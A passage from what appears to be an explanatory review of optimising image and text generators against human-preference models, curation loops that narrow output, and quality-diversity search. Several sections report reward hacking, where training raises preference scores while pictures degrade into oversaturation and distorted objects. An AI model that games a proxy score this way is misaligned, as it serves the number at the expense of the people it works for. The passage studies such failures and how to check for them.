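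Each population had 16 noise patterns, and the search ran for 15 steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, the best evolutionary algorithm reached a top ImageReward score of 1.61, compared with 1.41 for random sampling. The median score improved much more, from 0.38 to 1.38. Jajal and colleagues measured success with the same scores they had selected for, so their results show that evolution can raise predicted votes but not that people liked the pictures more.

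*Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) scores the chosen pictures with several preference models, which is an easy but partial check. If a picture's score improves on only one model, the gain may come from a quirk of that model. The check can't catch a fault that all the models miss.

Many researchers now train the generator itself with reinforcement learning. The generator makes a batch of pictures, a preference model scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like the high-scoring ones. This resembles selection in an evolutionary search, though training adjusts one generator instead of breeding a population.

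*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a run in which HPSv2 scores kept rising while picture quality collapsed after about 160 steps, with severely oversaturated colours. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation of a proxy. The proxy here is the score, which stands in for what people want.

There is less evidence from human judges, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), six people made 7,650 comparisons without knowing how the pictures had been made. Pictures optimised for HPSv3, or for an image-quality score called Q-Align, ranked significantly below the generator's original pictures. Pictures optimised for the paper's own model of individual taste generally ranked above the originals. Only six people judged the pictures, though, and all six had contributed to that model's training data.

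*Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) compares a standard training method with a variant whose pictures got slightly lower scores from the preference models. But human judges chose the variant's pictures 68% of the time on aesthetics and 69% on image quality. With the standard method, training on HPSv2.1 scores produced abnormal lighting and exaggerated highlights, and training on PickScore scores produced dark tones and blurred edges.

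These findings also limit what we can conclude from HPSv3++'s win over HPSv3. Both sets of pictures came from optimised generators. If optimising for HPSv3 had made the pictures worse, as it did for the six judges, the HPSv3++ pictures could win easily without being better than the originals.

### Why approval falls while the score rises

Selection favours pictures that the model overrates, as it does with a surrogate for a single user, but approval falls only if the model's errors also grow as the search moves away from the pictures that people voted on.

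Suppose people like stronger colour up to a point, and the true appeal of a picture with *x* units of extra colour is 4*x* − *x*². The votes cover only pictures with *x* between 0 and 1, where more colour always wins. A simple model might fit these votes with the straight line 3*x*.

| Extra colour | Predicted appeal | True appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
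| 4 | 12 | 0 |

The model does well on any test drawn from the original votes, but a search guided by it improves the pictures only until *x* = 2. After that, the pictures get steadily worse while their predicted appeal keeps rising.

Hong and colleagues looked for such errors in real models. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several scores. Training on HPS gave oversaturated pictures, and every score led to distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. They then collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pairing a picture that had a visible fault of this kind with one that had none. HPS rated the faultless picture higher in only 53% of pairs. ImageReward did so in 68%, and an older aesthetic score in 42%, which is worse than guessing.

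If a bent racket barely affects the score, selection does little to remove bent rackets. A change that brightens the colours and bends the racket then counts as an improvement.

The training method can make matters worse by exaggerating small differences in score. *Pref-GRPO* points out that GRPO, a common method, adjusts each picture's score by subtracting the average for all the pictures made from the same prompt, then dividing by the spread of their scores. Scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, exactly as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would. A person might call the first three pictures a tie, but the generator is trained as if one were clearly better.

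### Adding checks to the score

Ban and colleagues had the same trouble with a model trained on millions of votes. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a publicly available image generator, on the Arena model's score alone and on PickScore alone. In both cases the score kept rising, while quality, as judged by the vision-language model Gemini 3.5 Flash, soon levelled off and then fell. Even at their best points in training, the Arena version won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator, and the PickScore version 46.1%.

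The researchers then added other scores. A language model turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions about what the picture should contain, and a vision-language model answered them for each picture. A second list of questions covered unwanted additions. The researchers used it only for prompts that had to be followed strictly, because a user who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy with flowers beside it.

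They also examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults: garbled text nobody had requested, and photographic realism where the prompt asked for another style. They built detectors for both, and when one finds a fault, the program cancels any positive contribution from the preference model. A picture without either fault gets no bonus. Awarding points for passing the detectors would give the generator another score to exploit, and in a trial of that rule the win rate against the original was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the cancelling rule.

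The final generator averaged the weights of two versions, one trained with the detectors and one without. It gained 69 Elo points over the original in live votes on Arena, enough to win about 60% of contests between the two. These blind human votes are better evidence than machine judgments. But all the researchers list Arena as an affiliation. Visitors to the site also supplied both the training votes and the final grades, so the gain may be smaller among other people. Live voters never judged the versions trained on preference alone, so the evidence that those versions were worse comes from machine judges.

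With the checklists but no detectors, a preference model trained on 100,000 votes led to a win rate of 60.7%. Training on about 56 times as many votes raised it only to 64.2%.

### A machine judge for moving creatures

General-purpose vision-language models can replace the voter without any special training, as Gemini did in the rebuilt version of Picbreeder. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) used one to breed virtual creatures. Each creature is made of blocks on a seven-by-seven grid, some of which stretch and shrink to make it move. Gemma 3, a small model from Google, was given four snapshots of each of two creatures and chose the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly", "solemnly", "dynamically" or "motionlessly". The program repeated the comparison with the positions swapped, and accepted a choice only if the model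 picked the same creature both times.

In comparisons between creatures from the first population and creatures from the final one, after 50 generations, Gemma chose the final ones more often for all five words. Selection therefore worked by Gemma's standard, but this result doesn't show whether people would agree.

Miyazaki and colleagues compared the model with nine students, who each guided one run of 20 generations using one of the first three words. In the first generation, the students saw the same pairs as the model and agreed with its choices 43% of the time for "adorably", 62% for "weirdly" and 56% for "solemnly". With 90 choices per word, guessing would usually produce between about 40% and 60% agreement, so only "weirdly" shows any sign of real agreement. The researchers note that the students may also have been inconsistent with themselves, which the experiment could not test.

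The final creatures were more alike than those figures suggest. Under "weirdly", both the students and the model bred bodies that opened out widely. Under "solemnly", both bred nearly square ones, though the students favoured solid bodies and the model often produced hollow ones. The researchers judged these similarities by eye and with a map based on descriptions that Gemma itself had written. In a stronger test, new people would compare the model's final creatures with the students' without knowing which were which.

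The study also shows why a substitute for the human voter is appealing. Each student made 600 choices, and most said the repetition was a burden, although they generally found the task interesting.

### Losing a judge who can change their mind

Some searches produce too many pictures for people to judge. Ban and colleagues' program generated 1,152 pictures at each training step for FLUX.2-dev, or 172,800 over 150 steps, whereas each of Hall and Yaman's raters scored 375 in a whole run. A fixed model also gives the same picture the same score every time, so researchers can repeat a search and compare methods without the drift and fatigue of human judges.

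That consistency becomes a drawback when the user's wishes change. Someone who has seen ten glaring sunsets may want something more subdued, but a fixed model will score the eleventh as highly as the first. In Hall and Yaman's experiment, the program occasionally replaced an image that was too similar to another with a new one from elsewhere in the generator's range. Raters scored 14 of the 17 replacements above their generation's average, even though the rest of the population had been through selection. The raters may have welcomed the change, an effect that a model can't capture if it scores each picture by itself.

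In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a review of research on optimising image generators, Yan and Cheng (2026) use the term "Human-Proxy Gap" for the mismatch between what people want and what a program optimises. They distinguish it from ordinary prediction error. A user may first want a picture that follows the request closely, then care more about variety after seeing several. A model could predict the first preference perfectly and still steer the search wrongly after the change.

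People can still supervise a search by voting on a sample of the pictures that a preference model lets through, including the highest-scoring ones. Adding those votes to the training data would correct the model on the kinds of pictures the search has reached. In the colour example, a few votes between pictures at *x* = 2 and *x* = 4 would show that the straight line is wrong. The pictures in the *Pref-GRPO* run collapsed at around step 160. People looking at samples every 20 or 30 steps could have stopped the run in time, but the HPSv2 score would not have alerted them because it was rising.

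## How repeated selection narrows the results and changes taste

People's votes can correct a preference model, but they can also narrow what the generator itself produces. In a curation loop, developers repeatedly retrain a generator on those of its own pictures that people preferred, so people make each new choice from a range that earlier choices have already narrowed.

### Selection without genes

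*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Midjourney, an image generator. A user types a prompt, gets four pictures and asks for a larger version of one. JourneyDB, a public collection of generated pictures, contains only those that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns only from pictures that users chose.

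This is selection, but there are no genotypes to copy or cross. Heredity comes instead from the generator's tendency to produce each kind of picture, which retraining strengthens for the kinds people picked. The mathematical version of the loop also has no mutation, so a kind of picture that the first generator never makes can't appear later.

A curation loop narrows the output even if every vote is sincere and accurate, unlike over-optimisation, which depends on errors in a score. This narrowing also differs from what happened in DarwinTunes, where evolution stalled mostly because children no longer resembled their parents.

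### The arithmetic of a mild preference

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, write one round of the loop as

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = (1 − η) *p*_ref(*x*) + η *p*ₜ(*x*) *H*(*x*)

- *p*ₜ(*x*) is the share of the generator's output that is of kind *x* in round *t*.
- *p*_ref(*x*) is the share of that kind in the reference data, a fixed collection such as real photographs.
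- η is the fraction of the training data that comes from outputs people chose. If η is 1, there is no reference data.
- *H*(*x*) is the factor by which people's choices multiply the share of *x*.

To find *H*(*x*), take the average, over all the rivals that *x* might meet, of

*K* e^(τ*r*(*x*)) / (e^(τ*r*(*x*)) + e^(τ*r*(*x*₁)) + … + e^(τ*r*(*x*ₖ₋₁)))

Here *K* is the number of candidates on the screen, *r* is how much people like a candidate (the reward), and τ is the sharpness of their choices. Without the *K* in the numerator, the fraction is the probability that *x* wins, which is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two competitors. A kind that wins as often as chance predicts has an *H* of 1 and keeps its share.

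Suppose two kinds of picture start with equal shares, with a reward gap of 0.1, a sharpness of 5 and no reference data. In a direct contest, the preferred kind wins 62% of the time, because e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.622. If *K* is 2, half of all screens show two pictures of the same kind, so the choice doesn't affect the shares. The preferred kind's new share is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.622, or about 56%. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, it is about 59%. As *K* grows without limit, the mix on each screen approaches the overall shares, and the preferred kind's new share approaches 62%.

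If people's preferences stay the same, the advantage compounds.

| Rounds | Preferred kind's share, *K* = 2 | Preferred kind's share, *K* without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 62% |
| 2 | 62% | 73% |
| 5 | 78% | 92% |
| 10 | 93% | 99.3% |

After ten rounds, the other kind would still win 38% of direct votes but would make up only 7% of the output, or less than 1% with very large screens. The output of a curation loop can therefore make voters look nearly unanimous even when they are divided.

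### What survives when taste stays fixed

Ferbach and colleagues proved that when a generator trains only on its own outputs, curated according to fixed preferences, the average reward rises towards the highest level that the first generator could reach, and differences in reward disappear. (Strictly, the proof concerns the average of e^*r*, where *r* is the reward.) The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to how much the rewards vary, so it shrinks as the rewards become more alike.

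Some variety can survive. If landscapes and portraits tie for the highest reward, the theory predicts that both remain, in their original proportions. But it assumes that each new generator reproduces its training data perfectly. With a limited number of pictures per round, chance could eliminate one kind of picture even if people like it as much as the others.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of users. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures and the program kept 2,500. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the output narrowed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

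In a second test, the program rewarded pictures that the classifier could confidently assign to a class, no matter which one. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Human judges could unintentionally have a similar effect. If they always pick the sharpest picture, and a generator draws buildings more sharply than animals, animals will become rarer.

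### When people come to like what they see

Wei and colleagues let preferences change as well. They represent each kind of picture as a list of features, φ(*x*), and taste as a list of weights, *w*. The reward is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. After each round, taste moves towards the average features of the new output:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) *w*ₜ + β × (average features of the output in round *t* + 1)

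where β is how quickly people adapt. If it is 0.1, taste moves a tenth of the way towards the current output in every round.

This change can reverse the result. Suppose 90% of the output is of kind A, but people slightly prefer B, by a reward gap of 0.1. Suppose also that sharpness is again 5, *K* is very large, and the two kinds have no features in common. With fixed taste, B overtakes A in the fifth round. With β at 0.1, A's share falls only to 83% in the first two rounds, and by then people have seen so much of A that they prefer it. A is back above 90% by round four, and B eventually disappears.

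Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the system has a possible end point for every kind of output, where the generator makes only that kind and taste has moved to match it. They use the term "winner lock-in" for the eventual dominance of whichever item has an early advantage. Their proof of convergence needs a large advantage, though. For kinds with no features in common, it requires the eventual winner to start with more than seven-eighths of the output and taste to be close to it already.

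With enough reference data, every run ends in the same mixture of outputs and the same taste, wherever it starts. With a sharpness of 5, however, the proof allows curated outputs to make up only about one ten-billionth of the training data. Wei and colleagues point out that their calculation assumes the worst case. The theorem therefore shows that some amount of reference data is enough, but not how much a developer needs.

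#### Simulated users

Their main experiments also used CIFAR-10, with 20 rounds of retraining and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. But when real photographs made up 90% of the training data, the ten classes stayed nearly equal, whichever class the users initially preferred.

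These runs are a weak test of changing taste because β was only 0.01. After 20 rounds, 82% (0.99²⁰) of the starting taste remained, so the collapse is roughly what the fixed-preference theory predicts. With 90% real photographs, the two sets of users received similar pictures, but the same calculation implies that they still wanted different ones. Wei and colleagues also varied β and report that doing so mainly changed how fast preferences moved.

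The bigger gap is that the users' responses came from a formula, which assumes that people come to like whatever they see most. They might instead get bored of it, as Hall and Yaman's raters may have done when images became too similar. If boredom is strong enough, a loop could move from one style to another without settling.

Wei and colleagues support their assumption with studies in which AI writing tools changed the tone of people's prose, shifted their opinions or made their work more alike. None of those findings is about which pictures or stories people enjoy. The mere-exposure effect, a psychological finding from the 1960s, is a closer match because it concerns people's tendency to like things more after encountering them often. Researchers could test the assumption directly by randomly assigning people to see mostly one of two visual styles for a month, then having them vote between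 new pictures in both styles. Repeating the vote after a few weeks away would show whether any change lasted.

### How reference data limits the narrowing

Even a little reference data can stop a kind from disappearing. In the earlier example with two equal kinds, fixed taste and a very large *K*, the preferred kind's share approaches 100% in the long run without reference data. If reference data with equal amounts of both kinds makes up a tenth of each round's training data, that share settles at 88%. If it makes up half, the share settles at 61%.

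Ferbach and colleagues found a similar effect when two-thirds of the training data was real. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Their theory also gives a limit on how far the output can move from the reference data, as long as curated outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the total, where *K* is the number of options a user chooses from. With four pictures, the threshold is a quarter.

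A developer can get more from reference data by choosing its contents. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, simulated users preferred aeroplanes, and the aim was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output. When reference data drawn equally from all ten classes made up half the training data, each of the four fell below 8%. A reference set designed for the task kept them between 8.4% and 11.3% while supplying only a third of the training data. Someone still has to decide which kinds to protect, and the method can't protect a style nobody listed.

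Reference data may also be too weak to counter dishonest votes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that real data pulled the output back towards its original mixture, but that a limited amount didn't protect against choices made to mislead the generator. The reference data also has to come from outside the loop. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, already contains generated ones.

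### A preference for the typical

Even a single round of training on human preferences may be enough to narrow the range of a model's output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this narrowing to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text.

In HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of AI assistants' answers, raters tended to score more typical answers as more helpful. The analysis compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question that raters had judged equally correct. It measured typicality as the probability of an answer according to a base model, a language model that hasn't yet trained on human preferences. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

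Zhang and colleagues then worked out what such a bias does in training. Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's probability for each is proportional to

(base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/*b*

and *b* is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. Suppose a base model has three equally good jokes about coffee, which it tells 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 4, the trained model tells them 87%, 11% and 2% of the time. The raters' small bias acts as a tie-breaker, and the most familiar joke crowds out two that are just as good.

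The ratings are weaker evidence about creative work because they concern assistants' answers. An answer's helpfulness depends on more than its correctness, so α may partly reflect clarity, which is a merit in an explanation. The ratings don't show whether readers of fiction have the same bias, although the general readers who liked AI prose for being easy to follow suggest that some do.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. They report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for answers one at a time. The probabilities may not be the important part, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as simply asking for all the answers together, and sometimes worse.

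### Do different models give the same answers?

Switching to another model may not bring much variety if developers train their models on similar text and preferences. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to 100 open-ended requests. The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

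Jiang and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family gave exactly the same motto when asked for one about success and wealth. Among metaphors about time, the researchers saw two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

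Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are around 0.1, though they call these a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8.

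Some of the effect remains after this correction. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even with settings meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the metaphors in original answers from 43 of the models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of these answers, while many other metaphors were rare, including weaving at 3.3%. However, time was an unusually favourable example because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested on newer models.

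The rare ideas matter because a model that still produces them occasionally can be prompted to produce them more often. Among answers that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% when the prompt asked for startling imagery or for something other than the obvious metaphor. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and more answers were too unclear to classify.

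### A fault or a satisfied audience

Converging on what people like isn't always a fault. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* points out that narrowing helps when a model settles on efficient computer code, but does harm when it leaves out legitimate differences of opinion. For creative work, it is useful to ask what the output would look like if the model simply reflected its audience.

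Some narrowing serves nobody's taste. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests where every option should have come up equally often, and more than 94% of the answers were the same option. The paper traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. If that training narrows choices nobody has a preference about, it may also narrow a model's choice of metaphors.

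A comparison with people would help settle the matter. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so constantly might be copying a human habit. If 90% of people asked for a metaphor about time chose a river, the models would be no narrower than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers on a crowdsourcing site, but didn't use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. Collecting answers in a supervised classroom would reduce that risk.

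Even a perfect match wouldn't show that readers are satisfied, because people may write clichés and still prefer to read something fresher. Researchers could show readers a common metaphor beside a rare one of similar quality and count the votes. If the rare one gets 38% of the votes but makes up 1% of the model's output, the model has exaggerated the majority's preference. If a repeat vote shows that the same readers consistently prefer the rare one, the model serves them badly.

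Jiang and colleagues' data suggest that such groups may be common. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and found wide disagreement about many of them. Preference models also matched people's average ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. Part of that drop is automatic, since correlations shrink when the ratings hardly vary. But if a preference model gives different scores to two answers that people like equally, training on those scores can eliminate one for no good reason.

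Votes on single outputs also don't measure how repetitive the outputs seem to people who see many of them. Each of 300 students may be pleased with a poem about the river of time, but the teacher who reads all 300 poems may not be. To measure this, researchers would have to ask people to judge whole collections.

If exposure does change taste, satisfaction at the end of a loop is even weaker evidence. In Wei and colleagues' model, users who end up with nothing but aeroplanes are as content as users who end up with nothing but cats. Researchers could check for this effect by adapting the experiment in which separate groups of listeners made different songs into hits. They could start several curation loops from the same generator, give each its own randomly assigned group of people, and vary which style is common at the beginning. If every group ended up with much the same work, that would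 probably reflect tastes they already shared. If the groups ended up with different work and each preferred its own, the loops would have helped to create those preferences.

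## Searching for several kinds of good work at once

Novelty search is one way to keep a search from settling on whatever scores highest. It rewards a candidate only for being unlike those the program has already found, and does not score quality.

### Rewarding difference

The program first needs a way to describe each candidate, such as the average brightness of a picture or the place where a robot stops. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from the *k* earlier candidates most like it:

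ρ(*x*) = (dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)) / *k*

where μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest neighbours. Suppose the program describes pictures by brightness, from 0 for black to 10 for white, and *k* is 2. It has already found pictures at 3, 4, 4 and 5. A new picture at 4 has a novelty of 0. One at 10 has a novelty of (5 + 6) / 2 = 5.5, so the program breeds from it, even though it is a blank white screen.

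The reward for white soon fades, since a second white screen scores 2.5 and a third scores 0. Other worthless pictures, such as random static, can stay novel forever. If the program measures distance by comparing pictures point by point, each new screen of static is about as far from the earlier ones as those are from each other, although people would see the same grey fuzz every time.

Novelty search works better when the description captures a difference that matters. Its inventors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, tested it on simulated robots in mazes, describing each robot by where it stopped. At first the search collects robots that do nothing, run in circles or get stuck in corners. Once it has enough of those, it rewards only robots that reach new parts of the maze. Rewarding closeness to the goal works less well in these mazes, because it draws robots into dead ends near the goal.

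### A person choosing among the novelties

Woolley and Stanley (2012) let a person decide which novelties were worth pursuing in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*. The user saw the paths of 12 robots at a time, selected the promising ones and pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred the next generation in the usual way. "Novelty" ran a background search from the selected robots until it had found at least 12 that differed enough from everything tried so far. "Optimize" ran an automatic search for the finish, which is useful once a robot gets close to it.

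Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms each solved two mazes five times. The table gives the average number of robots that each method tested before one reached the finish.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the three buttons | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Automatic search rewarded for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
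| Automatic search rewarded for closeness to the finish | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

Users made about 30 choices per run, and each run took five to seven minutes, including the background searches. They chose "Novelty" more often than either of the other buttons.

Users' ability to see the way through the maze may explain some of their advantage, but probably not all of it. The search in the third row of the table was rewarded for following the correct route and still needed over three times as many robots as the search with users. Woolley and Stanley think users also noticed things that are hard to put in a formula, such as a robot making needless loops.

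The experiment had no group using "Step" alone, so it doesn't show how much the novelty button added to ordinary interactive evolution. It is also weak evidence about art, because everyone can recognise a robot that has reached the finish, and the place where a robot stops is a natural way to describe what it did. Someone applying the method to pictures would have to decide which differences count as novel, and a poor choice could fill the user's screen with static.

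### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search selects for quality again, but only compares candidates of the same kind. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible kinds into a grid of cells. A new candidate enters its cell if the cell is empty or if the candidate scores higher than the current occupant, as described in *DEI* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites to evolve programs that fight one another.

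Suppose a designer sorts posters into four cells by whether they are dark or bright and simple or busy. Each poster gets a score out of 10.

| New poster | Parent | Kind | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Dark, simple | 6 | Fills an empty cell |
| B | – | Bright, simple | 4 | Fills an empty cell |
| C | A | Dark, simple | 5 | Discarded, because A scores higher |
| D | A | Dark, busy | 2 | Fills an empty cell |
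| E | D | Bright, busy | 7 | Fills an empty cell |
| F | E | Bright, simple | 6 | Replaces B |

The grid now holds A, D, E and F. A search that kept only the two highest scorers would have discarded D at once, and D was the parent of E, the best poster. The grid preserves unpromising ancestors much as Picbreeder's archive did, though it keeps only one candidate of each kind.

Researchers usually report two results for such a grid. Coverage is the share of cells the search has filled, here four out of four. The quality-diversity score is the sum of the occupants' scores, here 21.

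The grid protects variety only in the features the designer chooses. A funny poster and a sad one compete for the same cell if both are dark and simple, so only one will be kept. The designer also has to decide what to do about D, which scored only 2 but keeps its cell until something better replaces it. Hiding everything that scored below 3 from the final display would do no harm, but applying the same limit during the search would have removed E's parent.

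*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes a compromise in which the program breeds first from candidates that pass a test of success. According to the paper, choosing the test, score and features together is the main difficulty in designing such a search and requires an expert.

### Learning which differences people notice

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the expert's list of features with judgements of similarity. A judge sees a reference picture and two others, and picks which of the two is more like the reference, without having to name what makes them alike.

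The program converts each picture into 512 numbers with CLIP, then reduces those to two, which give the picture's position on the grid. It learns how to do the reduction by lowering

loss = max(0, *m* + *D*(reference, similar) − *D*(reference, other))

where *D* is the distance between two pictures on the grid and *m* is a safety margin. Suppose *m* is 0.5, and the program has put the picture that the judge called similar at a distance of 2 and the other at a distance of 1. The loss is 1.5. If training changes the reduction so that the distances swap, the loss is zero. After many judgements, pictures that people find alike should share a cell, while pictures they find different compete separately. When the program evolved pictures of a bear in a national park, one direction of the grid roughly followed the size of the bear and the other ran from rocky landscapes to green ones.

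The first pictures in a search are often poor, and the differences between them may not be the ones that matter later. The program therefore collects new judgements as the search goes on. Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, where the hand's position was the difference that mattered and a formula could replace the human judge. With all 1,000 judgements made at the start, the search reached 62.7% of the positions in the test grid. Spreading the same number over four rounds raised this to 77.3%, close to the 79.5% reached by a search that used the true positions. When the researchers reversed a fifth of the answers, the method still did better than rivals that used no judgements.

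#### Asking people about whole sets

For pictures, the search used 10,000 judgements from DreamSim, a model trained on about 20,000 human judgements of similarity. The genotype was the noise from which Stable Diffusion made a picture, and quality was how closely the picture matched the prompt, as measured by CLIP. The grid had 400 cells.

The researchers then showed people two sets of 16 pictures for the same prompt. One set came from the grid, and the other consisted of random outputs from the same generator, chosen for their high CLIP scores. The researchers collected 50 answers for each of 100 prompts. People preferred the grid's set 58.4% of the time and the other set 31.9% of the time, with the rest undecided. They found the grid's set more varied 66.7% of the time, against 24.8% for the other.

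People saw the variety they were judging, so this is evidence that votes on single outputs can't provide. But the researchers also picked the two sets differently. In the published example, the grid's set came from evenly spaced parts of the grid, while the comparison set held the closest matches to the prompt, which may well resemble one another. If the researchers had placed the random pictures on the same learned grid and shown people an equally spread-out selection, they could have measured how much of the gain came from the search.

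*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presented a similar method at about the same time. Much of the later work has tried to do without people. The method in *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025), for example, learns its categories from the candidates. Ding and colleagues warn that such methods tend to find whatever varies most among the current candidates, which for pictures might be the colour of the background.

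A model can apparently match people's sense of variety in some tasks. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), three people sorted ten batches of hypotheses into groups of similar ideas. An automatic measure ranked the batches by variety in nearly the same order as the people's groups did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The batches ranged from far less varied than what people produced without AI to more varied, so they were probably easier to rank than ten similar batches would have been.

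Judgements of variety also depend on quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had people rate sets of five stories from language models trained in three ways. People rated one method's stories only 1.8 out of 5 for quality. Relative to the other methods, its sets also scored lower for variety with people than on an automatic measure. The paper suggests that readers are reluctant to call a set of bad stories diverse. If so, a grid completely filled with weak candidates could still strike people as monotonous.

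Few of these studies examine whether variety makes work more creative. One exception is *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), which combined a base language model with a preference-trained version to get answers that were both varied and good. Raters judged the combination's outputs the most creative for 79.6% of prompts in one collection and 61.8% in another. They also rated its answers higher in quality than those of the preference-trained model, so the result can't be credited to variety alone.

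### A separate score for each taste

A grid keeps different kinds of work, but one score still decides the winner in each cell. A system can instead keep a separate score for each group of people, or for each person. The two groups of listeners who disagreed about three tunes would then each get their favourite instead of the compromise.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) looked for groups of this kind among readers of stories. It trained a small model for each reader to predict their judgements from measurable features of the text, then sorted the readers into two groups by which features mattered most to them. General readers mostly fell into one group and critics and other experts into the other, although the sorting used no information about expertise. Literature students were split between the two. But the readers came from five separate studies, and the general readers and experts had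 mostly taken part in different ones, so differences between the studies could explain some of the split.

#### What a personal model gains

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people 100 pairs of short passages each, most of them by human writers, and asked them to choose one passage from each pair. A model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy. With only 15 choices, accuracy was still around 70%. Adding readers' answers to a survey about their habits and tastes didn't reliably improve the predictions.

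A pooled model reached 67.7%, but the eight-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of personal models. The pooled model predicted the majority's choice, and with 6,000 choices spread over 2,000 pairs, a majority typically meant two readers out of three, so one careless reader could reverse it. In a fair comparison, both models would predict the same individual's choices.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* comes closer to that. Its 70,000 ratings cover about 5,000 generated images, each rated by 15 people. A new user rates 15 images, and the program finds the five earlier users with the most similar preferences. It then combines what it learned about them to predict the new user's taste. Pei and Takagi had suggested drawing on earlier users in much the same way.

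For new users, the personal model correctly predicted which of two images a user had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a pooled model. Even this two-point gap may not be entirely due to personalisation, because the researchers didn't retrain HPSv3 on their rating data. They did test their own model without information about the user, but only on average ratings, not individual ones.

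Many of the errors involved images the user had rated almost equally. When the researchers left out close ratings, the personal model's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3 also improved, and the gap between the two widened slightly.

Another test used only pairs on which two users had opposite preferences. A model that scores each item the same for every user can do no better than chance on these pairs. The personal model was right 61.4% of the time for users whose ratings it had trained on, and 55.2% for new users. It had clearly learned something about individual taste, but not much that helped with new users.

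The six people who judged optimised pictures also compared pictures fitted to their own taste with pictures fitted to someone else's. Pictures fitted to the judge's own taste scored 1,065 Elo points, those fitted to someone else's scored 1,038, and the original pictures scored 1,016. A lead of 27 points means winning about 54% of direct contests. Nearly half of the 49-point improvement over the originals therefore didn't depend on whose taste the program used.

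The same model can represent a group by averaging its members. When the researchers optimised pictures for younger users, the colours became more saturated. They conclude that in pooled models, a dominant group's taste stands in for everybody's. Younger and older people didn't judge those pictures, though, so the only evidence is the model's predictions of what each group likes.

#### Keeping the data cheap

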